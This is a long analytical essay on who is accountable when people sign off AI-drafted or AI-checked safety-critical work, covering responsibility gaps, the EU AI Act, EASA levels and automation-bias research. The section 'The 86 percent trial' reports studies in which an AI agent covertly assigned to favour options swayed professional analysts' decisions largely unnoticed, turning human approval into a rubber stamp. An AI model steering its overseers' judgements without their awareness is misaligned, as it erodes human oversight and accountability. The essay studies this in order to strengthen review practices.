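Perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning algorithm does. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them controls it and can predict what it will do. A machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither can foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

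Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon committed a war crime, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmer for a choice nobody could predict, or the commanding officer for a choice they did not control. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, so he concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

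A sign-off partly avoids the problem because it settles in advance who will be accountable. A GFR who relies on an AI check of the brake figures may have been unable to predict a particular error, but chose to rely on the check and could have refused. It seems fair to ask the GFR to justify that choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, also treats the gap as a reason to make a named person or organisation accountable. This works only if the person has real authority and enough information and time to use it. Otherwise, the person who signs may be blamed simply for being the human closest to the error.

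Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied to the earlier arguments in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argued that people had been using one name for several problems:

- Nobody may deserve blame for a harm.
- The people involved may be unable to explain to one another what they and the system did.
- Officials may be unable to account for a decision to the public.
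- Engineers and users may not recognise or meet their duty to prevent harm in the first place.

Learning machines can make each of these worse, but so can badly designed organisations and laws. Nobody has established who opened the door plug at Renton, for instance, and no AI was involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore argued that the gaps are avoidable, but that no single measure, such as a new liability rule, could close them all. They wanted designers to consider the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine itself. The whole arrangement should respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

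This account is more convincing than the choice Matthias offers between abandoning the machines and accepting the gap, and it also shows the limits of a signature. Naming a GFR identifies who must explain an approval to the government, but the other gaps may remain open if that GFR does not understand what the checking program can miss.

### Companies have no minds either

Defenders of machine accountability can answer much of this by pointing to companies. A company cannot suffer or go to prison, and it has no will apart from the people who run it, yet courts punish companies and companies change their conduct as a result. If a company without a mind can be accountable, an AI with its own assets and compulsory insurance might be too. Its insurer would have a reason to test it and could charge more for an error-prone model. The insurer might also compensate victims more reliably than a bankrupt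 mechanic could.

Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic, wrote the academic paper behind the Argentine bill. According to Pessarini, Kargieman's proposal includes oversight bodies, insurance, a switch to turn the system off and a human committee that would share liability. Critics complain that the bill does not specify any of these.

Companies can be held accountable although they are not conscious, so accountability does not require consciousness. But a fine works on a company because people feel its effects. Shareholders lose money, directors may lose their jobs, and managers may order more inspections to avoid another fine. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* argued that company law accepts limited liability but has always expected somebody to answer for what a company does. Kargieman's committee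 would put people back in that position. If its members could lose their own money when the AI made a bad decision, they would have a reason to supervise it, and it is hard to see what making the AI accountable would add.

Making an AI a legal person might also weaken human accountability. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that the law could do this, with whatever rights and duties legislators chose. They opposed it because people could use the AI to shield themselves from liability. One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989, Britain's highest court held that the member states did not have to pay its creditors, because the council was a legal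 person separate from them.

AI would make liability shields much cheaper. A paper by Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), argues that because an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, owners can split one business into many entities with little capital each. For example, a company with $80 million might approve procedures for eighty aircraft. If a bad approval destroys an $80 million aircraft, the company can pay for it. If its owners had first divided the business into eighty AI entities with $1 million each, the entity at fault could pay only $1 million, and the other $79 million would be safe from the claim.

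Insurance would not easily solve this. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but all eighty entities might run on the same model and misread the same brake data. Zucca argues that such shared defects make the model developer's incentives decisive, and that the developer bears only a small part of the harm under current liability rules.

Insurance also replaces only the financial part of accountability. The government already acts as insurer for the flights that a GFR approves, but the GFR still has to explain the approval. With an insured AI, victims could be fully compensated, but investigators might have nobody to question about why it was in use.

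Milei's best argument is that legal personality would bring AI agents within reach of the authorities. That could be valuable for an agent trading online with no identifiable owner, but it is much less relevant to a reactor or a repair station, where a licence or certificate already identifies an accountable company. The case against making an algorithm the accountable party in hazardous work is strong, but it depends on how people would use the arrangement and could weaken if that changed. Ghanem likewise accepts that a jurisdiction could choose differently.

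### Who answers and who checks

None of these arguments shows that a person must do the checking. Ghanem identifies three jobs that should stay with people: deciding what a system should do, answering for it and being able to stop it. None of these requires a person to approve every action. Machines can already do some checking well. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, autonomous systems found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities planted in software and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found.

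How safe it is to leave the checking to a machine depends partly on whether it misses the same errors that the drafting tool makes. Ghanem gives a formula for this, in which *b* is the chance that the drafter makes an error in a given case and *t* is the chance that the checker misses it:

share of cases with an undetected error = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases where the drafter tends to make them. Suppose an AI tool puts a dangerous error in 2 percent of the engine-run procedures it drafts, and a checking tool misses 5 percent of the errors that testers plant. If the two tools' weaknesses are unrelated, about one in every 1,000 procedures will contain an undetected error. But if both tools use the same model, the checker might miss 40 percent of the drafter's errors, and eight in every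 1,000 procedures would contain one that went undetected. A GFR who signed all 1,000 procedures would be equally accountable in either case.

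## What must the person who signs understand?

A GFR can be fully accountable for an AI-checked procedure without having understood it. Some rules therefore make understanding a condition of signing, since it might prevent an accident, while sanctions come after one. The oldest of these rules predate AI, are still binding, and concern understanding of the work itself. The newer ones also cover the machine, but most are still proposals or advice.

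### The mechanic and the engineer

Under 14 CFR 65.81(b), US mechanics may use the privileges of their certificate only if they understand the manufacturer's current instructions and the maintenance manuals for the specific operation. The mechanic who signs for the Ohio business jet must therefore understand the instructions for its fuel pump, even after twenty years of fitting other pumps. If an AI assistant summarises the manual in six steps, the mechanic must still understand the manual itself.

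The rule does not require the mechanic to know why the manufacturer chose each figure. A mechanic can tighten a nut to 75 inch-pounds without being able to calculate that value, because the manufacturer's engineers have already calculated it.

Professional engineers face a stricter test. US state laws generally let them seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", though the definition varies. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, takes it to mean active involvement from conception to completion. Under this advisory definition, the engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them, so reading someone else's finished drawings is not enough.

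NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied this idea to AI in Case 24-02. An environmental engineer used a text generator to draft a report on a contaminant, then checked the draft thoroughly. For the same client, the engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for groundwater equipment, but reviewed them only at a high level. The client found misaligned dimensions and noticed that the plans left out safety features required by local regulations.

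The Board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It accepted the use of AI to draft the report because the engineer had the expertise to check the text and had done so. It did criticise the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into a public tool. It found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge of them.

This opinion is also advisory. By NSPE's description, even a very careful reading of finished drawings would not amount to responsible charge. The Board seems to have treated the AI as the engineer's tool rather than as another designer whose finished work the engineer was reviewing. That view suits a tool that draws what it is told to draw, but it is less suited to an agent that chooses the layout, sizes the pipes and delivers a full set of plans overnight. An engineer could probably keep responsible charge of such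 work by setting the design criteria, choosing between the main alternatives and checking the critical calculations along the way, though a state licensing board might still disagree.

### Is 100 inch-pounds right?

Suppose the mechanic in Ohio asks an AI assistant how far to tighten the nuts that hold the new fuel pump. The assistant recommends a torque, or turning force, of 100 inch-pounds, and shows its working with a standard formula:

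torque = K × bolt diameter × clamping force

K allows for friction. The assistant uses 0.2, a common value for dry steel threads, with a quarter-inch bolt and a clamping force of 2,000 pounds. The torque is 0.2 × 0.25 × 2,000, or 100 inch-pounds.

This explanation is easy to follow, and we can suppose that the assistant really did reach the value this way, but the value is wrong. The pump's manual requires lubricated threads, which lowers K to about 0.15, so the correct torque is 0.15 × 0.25 × 2,000, or 75 inch-pounds. At 100 inch-pounds, the lubricated bolts would clamp the pump with about 2,670 pounds of force, a third more than its designers intended, and might crack the mounting flange.

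Explainability is the extent to which people can be given understandable and correct reasons for an AI system's output. The assistant does well by this measure, but its output is still wrong. Checking the current manual, which gives 75 inch-pounds for this pump, would reveal the mistake.

The tool's general reliability is a separate matter. Even if the repair station had tested the assistant on 1,000 torque questions and found 995 answers correct, the mechanic would not know from that record whether today's answer was correct. If all five errors had involved lubricated threads, the average would badly overstate the assistant's reliability for this pump.

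Some tools also display a confidence score. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the British nuclear regulator, warns that such scores are approximations at best and nobody should treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. A label reading "98% confident" beside the 100 inch-pounds would not mean a 2 percent chance of error.

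The mechanic needs the evidence more than the explanation or the tool's test record. The evidence takes a minute to find, and section 65.81(b) already requires the mechanic to understand the instructions that contain it. Other people involved with the same bolt need different things.

| Person | Decision | What they most need |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Sign for a pump fitted to a published torque | The value in the current manual, and a properly calibrated wrench |
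| Engineer | Approve a torque for a new repair that no manual covers | An independent calculation or a test |
| Repair station manager | Let mechanics use the assistant | Its error record on this kind of question, including where the errors cluster |
| Accident investigator | Work out why a flange cracked | Logs, and a detailed account of how the tool produced its answer |

The explanation is most useful to the engineer in the second row, who has no published figure to compare with the assistant's. It shows that the assistant assumed dry threads, so the engineer knows to check that assumption. The explanation only identifies where a mistake might be, and the engineer still has to check each place.

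A tool's general reliability matters more when the signer cannot check its individual answers. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), made a similar distinction in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying them. It may not need qualification if they do verify the outputs that way.

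### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but the start dates for its main duties have moved. Most duties for "high-risk" systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, as Mandarà and Gogni describe in *Digital Omnibus On AI*. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. On that timetable, none of the three articles below applies yet.

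Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the organisation that uses it instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may go wrong, so that users can interpret the output and use it properly. In the torque example, the supplier might have to disclose that the assistant tends to assume dry threads.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without adequate checking. This is mainly a design duty, so a supplier could meet it by building a good interface even if the user never learned to read it.

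Article 26 partly deals with that problem by requiring the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that named an overseer but gave that person no power to reject an output would break the rule.

Together these articles cover the machine's limits better than they cover whether a particular output is right. A mechanic could read the supplier's instructions, complete the training and understand the assistant's reasoning, and still tighten the nuts to the wrong torque of 100 inch-pounds. The older rule, which requires the mechanic to consult the manual, does more to prevent that error.

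The Act also leaves large gaps in the fields where people sign for hazardous work. It excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In energy, its high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in managing or operating gas, heating or electricity supplies. An AI that monitors gas pressure for dangerous rises could well qualify, but one that drafts a work package for replacing a gas main may not, even though an error in such a package caused the Merrimack Valley explosions.

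Most of the Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA expected these to be the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Articles 13 and 14. The duty to assign competent overseers is in Article 26, in the next section, so Article 108 does not cover it. This may matter little in maintenance, because Part-145 already requires qualified certifying staff.

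### EASA's levels and explanations

EASA began working on AI before the Act existed. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper that shows industry what the agency is likely to expect. The paper is advisory, but EASA can apply its contents to a particular certification project, where they can become conditions for the applicant. By 2023 EASA had begun applying earlier versions to projects in this way.

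EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have over decisions. Its latest scheme also has a Level 0, for AI that processes information without dealing directly with a user.

| Level | What the AI does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the user can perceive | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out set tasks towards the user's goal | Directs, oversees and can override |
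| 2B | Works with the user on a shared goal, and can renegotiate who does what | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts | No user is involved |

The torque assistant is at Level 1B. So is an agent that recommends whether a GFR should approve a draft, as long as the GFR decides. Level 2 is harder to reconcile with sign-offs because the AI may select and carry out some actions automatically, although EASA states that the user remains accountable. A system that approved each revision unless the GFR objected within an hour would arguably count as Level 2, yet a revision could take effect without the GFR having read it or anyone having decided to approve it.

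EASA acknowledged in 2024 that giving authority to the AI at Level 3 would affect accountability and would need separate treatment. It also concluded that a Level 3B system need not provide explanations to a user during operation, because there would be no user. Engineers and investigators would still need explanations.

EASA's approach to explainability depends on who needs the explanation. Users need information that suits their task, in a form and at a time that lets them act on it. Developers, certification officials and accident investigators need far more detail about how the model works, including where it performs badly. A pilot with thirty seconds to choose a diversion airport couldn't use a map of a neural network's weights, but an investigator might need one. EASA puts maintenance staff in both groups, which makes sense because a mechanic may use an AI tool for one job and have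 to work out why an aircraft's own AI went wrong in another.

The concept paper turns this into objectives for whoever seeks approval of a system. Explanations should be clear and valid, and users should be able to ask for more detail. Training should prepare users for warnings that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for. An explanation counts as relevant only if its recipient can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate.

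This last objective is the most useful for a signer, because it brings explanation closer to evidence. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the sources the system used, for example when two pilots need to know that they are working from the same weather data. For the torque value, the most helpful explanation would be the number and revision date of a manual page that the mechanic could open, rather than the formula.

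Another EASA suggestion, that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, suits approvers less well. EASA notes that long explanations take effort to absorb, and brevity is right in a cockpit emergency. But a GFR with a week to consider an engine-run procedure has time to read, and the more the GFR trusts the checking tool, the more harm an unnoticed error can do. For approvals, it would be better to base the amount of detail on what could go wrong.

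EASA's binding rules on AI are still some way off. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications responding to the AI Act. The proposal is general and covers AI that assists people or works with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not let certified systems keep learning in operation. Barring such learning would help signers know that the tool in use is the one the company tested.

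AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, applying the general framework to specific fields of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but by 10 September EASA had neither responded to them nor issued the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Until the second proposal appears, nobody can say exactly what the framework would require of a repair station in Hamburg whose certifying staff use an AI assistant.

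The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and cautioned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority. Its position would rule out parts of Level 2 as well as Level 3.

EASA is meanwhile exploring Level 3. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which covers operations where the user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight in the draft. In one, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and in the other, a separate oversight system imitates a watchful human. The second might control an aircraft well, but it would still be unclear who had understood the decision. Like Issue 02, the draft is advisory.

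### Defence

The British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, published in November 2024, binds the ministry's staff, and contractors whose contracts include it. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and requires system design to explicitly include ways to achieve this. Another requires clear human responsibility for what the systems do.

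Under the directive, the ministry's main organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisations apply the principles. Such an officer might confirm that a fault-prediction tool for a patrol aircraft went through the proper ethical and safety review. An aviation duty holder must still decide whether the aircraft are safe enough to fly, and would need to know which faults the tool tends to miss. If each assumed that the other had asked about those faults, the gap would resemble the one in the Nimrod safety case.

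US defence policy is less specific about signers. The Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of AI technology, including how it is built and how it operates. A 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive is binding within the department, but it governs weapons, so it has little bearing on who approves an engine run.

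A presidential document, such as the national security memorandum of June 2026, instructs agencies but does not by itself amend a contract that a company has already signed, so a GFR's duties would stay as they are. The training and experience that GFRs already need should let them judge whether a draft on wheel chocks makes sense, but they would not know from these alone that the checking tool had never been given a case of an engine run on ice.

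### Nuclear power

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The paper carries a disclaimer that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, but it is a good indication of what an inspector might ask.

The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. Where a failure could be serious but people can check the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust process for checking it. Where there is no time to check, as when AI adjusts a reactor's controls, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failures. An AI-drafted emergency procedure belongs in the first group, since the plant can take weeks to review it.

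Reviewers would need to understand more than the draft. Suppose an AI proposed the two extra checks in the backup-pump procedure and explained, perhaps correctly, that they would stop crews from starting the wrong pump. The reviewer would also need to know that the checks could take the crew past the 10 minutes assumed in the safety analysis. The regulators give a similar example of an AI that finds turbine maintenance tasks a plant could drop. Dropping them might cause more unexpected turbine trips, each followed by a reactor shutdown that puts extra demand on the safety systems. A reviewer who checked only whether the AI had analysed the turbine data correctly would miss this risk.

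The joint paper contrasts AI with existing control-room equipment. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a circuit, and can usually tell from a second instrument when the first is wrong. Many AI systems give them no comparable way to connect inputs with outputs. The regulators worry that operators may second-guess a sound system or, more dangerously, trust it so completely that they check it only as a formality.

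The tool is also hard to vouch for. The regulators stated in 2024 that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. In March 2026, Adelard judged that AI components could not yet be as reliable as conventional software. British nuclear practice is normally to justify safety software with evidence of excellent development and independent checks on the finished product. Adelard found problems with applying both to AI, because engineers cannot trace each requirement to a part of the model and testing cannot cover enough of the possible inputs.

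That makes checking each output more important, and Adelard is more optimistic about uses that allow it. An AI that searches for a better design could fail most of the time and still be worth using if engineers could reliably recognise a good design. By the same reasoning, a tool that drafts 50.59 evaluations could be useful despite its errors if the preparer could find them. Adelard cautions that a wrong but highly plausible answer may show no sign of being wrong. As models improve, more of their remaining errors will probably be of this kind.

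Adelard also warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", expected to resolve problems that are hard to spot and that the AI cannot explain. It recommends systems that keep logs, let users return to an earlier trusted state and let them trace a result back to its data, so that a signer can find out where a number came from. ONR commissioned the work, but the recommendations are Adelard's and are not binding. Its proposed research topics include how to define explainability for nuclear operations and what competences AI users need, so a British site cannot yet look up either in a standard.

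International and American work is at a similar stage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments but does not license plants, published a survey of the opportunities and challenges in 2022. A later gap assessment for the NRC compared the NRC's regulatory framework with possible uses of AI. One of its points was that some provisions reserve tasks for certified professionals and were written without AI in mind. If a provision requires a certified person to perform a calculation, it may be unclear whether that person can have AI perform it and adopt the result. Responsible charge raises the same question for the engineer with the groundwater plans.

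### Could the signer do the job without the machine?

Adelard argues that to own an AI's output, nuclear operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. The mechanic meets this test because anyone who can read the manual can find the torque without the assistant. An engineer who can work through the eight questions of a 50.59 evaluation also meets it, but someone who has only ever approved AI-written evaluations might not.

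The test is too strict for some uses. No engineer could repeat by hand an AI's analysis of ten million sensor readings, which is often why the AI is used. A signer could reasonably rely on a different check there, such as opening up a sample of the pumps that the AI predicts will fail. The test seems about right for written procedures, though, because people have always been able to write and review them, and whoever approves a procedure should be able to say what is wrong with a bad one.

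Skills can fade, and this worries aviation professionals. In a survey published by EASA (2025), they feared that people would lose knowledge and ability if AI took over their tasks, and accountability was among their main concerns. Their average acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. The survey measured only attitudes, so it does not show that skills have declined or that the rejected uses were the dangerous ones.

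The three nuclear regulators suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. Someone who earned a certificate before the AI arrived would need regular practice to stay qualified, just as reactor operators must work several shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. A plant that let AI draft its 50.59 evaluations could have each preparer write a few every year without it.

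## How well do human approvers catch errors made by machines?

A reviewer who could write a good procedure may still sign a bad one that a machine wrote. The number of bad procedures that take effect depends on how many drafts are flawed and what share of the flaws the reviewer catches.

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 procedure changes for a plant, and 20 of them contain a dangerous flaw. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the flaws returns 18 drafts and lets 2 flawed ones through, while one who catches 50 percent returns 10 and lets 10 through. Their records look much alike, because nobody knows how many drafts they should have returned.

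A better tool might not reduce the number of flawed drafts that get approved, because reviewers may relax when they see fewer flaws. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of 20 flawed drafts, 2 get through. If a better tool cuts the flawed drafts to 10 but the reviewer now catches only 50 percent, 5 get through. Psychologists have studied since the 1990s whether people relax in this way.

### Missed events and a false fire

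In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flight simulation. The students watched gauges while doing other tasks, and half of them had an automated aid that reported events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the aid.

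Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator of a modern cockpit. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that no alarm announced. When the simulator displayed a false engine-fire message, every pilot shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed that it was healthy. About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

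A signature is supposed to help by making someone accountable, and the same researchers also tested the effect of accountability. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

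In another of the team's student experiments, pairs missed events and followed wrong advice about as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias led participants to follow wrong advice less often, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

### Experience, training and rare errors

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that usually works, appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. A GFR with one draft to read and no other pressing work may therefore do better than these experiments imply, but few GFRs are often in that position.

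Later experiments in medicine mostly agree, but suggest that experience gives some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after showing them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

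Skilled reviewers can also do worse with a computer's help. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a reason to stop looking.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Every doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for doctors who received unaltered advice.

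According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released five experiments in July 2026 in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could reply that they did not know. Participants who saw an AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Financial rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. A working tool is usually right, though, so these figures do not predict how often an engineer would be misled in practice.

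Another experiment points the other way. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how people supervise an AI agent that uses websites, some of them designed to trick visitors into unwanted purchases or choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising the agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent took and noticed less of the rest of the page. A reviewer with an AI-drafted work package might similarly check every step in it but miss one the AI left out.

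People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without a machine's advice. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If approving procedures works in the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of flaws as drafting software improves. The software may still be worth using, because software that makes a tenth as many errors leaves fewer undetected even if the reviewer misses four times as large a share of them.

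### Explanations can make matters worse

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to reject an AI's advice, and found that they made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was right. About 1,600 online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

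Human approvers miss errors partly because they judge a text by its appearance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. When an assistant cites a manual page for a torque value, the citation therefore helps only mechanics who open the manual, and it might make a wrong value more convincing to those who don't.

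Explanations do help when they make checking easier than doing the work again. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people were less likely to accept a wrong route when the explanation let them check it quickly, for example by highlighting the route so they could see if it ran through a wall. For a revised pump procedure, an equivalent explanation might compare each new step with the 10 minutes assumed in the safety analysis.

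### The 86 percent trial

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI developers are passing more of their own research, reviews and decisions to AI agents. It cites a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The paper gives this result as a reason to suspect that human approval can become a rubber stamp.

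In a narrower test, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the company that ran the trial. The analysts made four decisions about method, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent, and then a final recommendation. The researchers chose two defensible options for each decision and, without telling the analysts, tossed a coin to determine which one the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data.

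The 86 percent is an average over the four decisions about method. Agreement ranged from 81 percent on which farms to include to 92 percent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Because of the coin toss, an agent without influence would have matched the analysts' choices half the time. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, and *s* is the share of decisions that the agent's preference settled, then:

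agreement = *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

Agreement of 86 percent gives an *s* of 72 percent. In roughly seven decisions out of ten, then, the coin toss settled the choice.

Analysts who had taken a side before the agent presented its argument switched sides 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 percent when it agreed.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 percent of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured the alternative, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. In the main statistical model the difference was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. By that stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, but the earlier choices had shaped those results. In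 an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

The analysts rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents, who based their valuations on listing prices that researchers had altered, but largely denied using those prices. An investigator who asked a GFR whether an AI had influenced an approval could therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer.

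The 86 percent figure does not show that the analysts missed any errors, because neither option was wrong. They did only one task, with no licence or lives at risk, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences. Agreeing with a sound argument is also reasonable. The agents may even have prevented mistakes. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of another 11 who worked without an agent. This comparison is weak because those 11 had chosen to work without one and had less experience on average.

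The figure therefore applies poorly to the mechanic's torque, which a manual settles, and better to engineering judgements that no manual settles. Two competent engineers might disagree, for example, over whether a runaway aircraft on ice is "occasional" or "remote" under MIL-STD-882E. An agent that tended to prefer "remote" could move many such decisions to less senior officials without making a demonstrable error. Nobody has measured whether engineers would accept a machine's judgement as often as the analysts did, but it would be unwise to assume they would not.

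### Evidence from real safety work

All of these experiments used laboratory tasks or simulated cases, though several participants were pilots, doctors or analysts. None of them measured how often a GFR, a certifying mechanic or a 50.59 reviewer catches a machine's error during a real approval. The evidence from real approvals consists mostly of accidents, such as the Nimrod fire and the loss of the Alaska Airlines door plug. Accidents show that reviewers can miss serious errors, but nobody can calculate how often reviewers miss them without also knowing how many they caught.

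Tests of airport security come closer to a real measurement. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons and other banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had scanners, and finding such items was their whole job. But getting an object past a checkpoint is quite different from hiding a flaw in a written procedure, and the investigators knew the checkpoints' weaknesses.

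The most encouraging evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Software sorted the mammograms by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, guided by the software's marks. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 29 percent more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, with 44 percent less reading. The trial involved real patients and decisions, but it measured how well radiologists and software worked together, not how often the radiologists corrected the software.

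### The nearest human takes the blame

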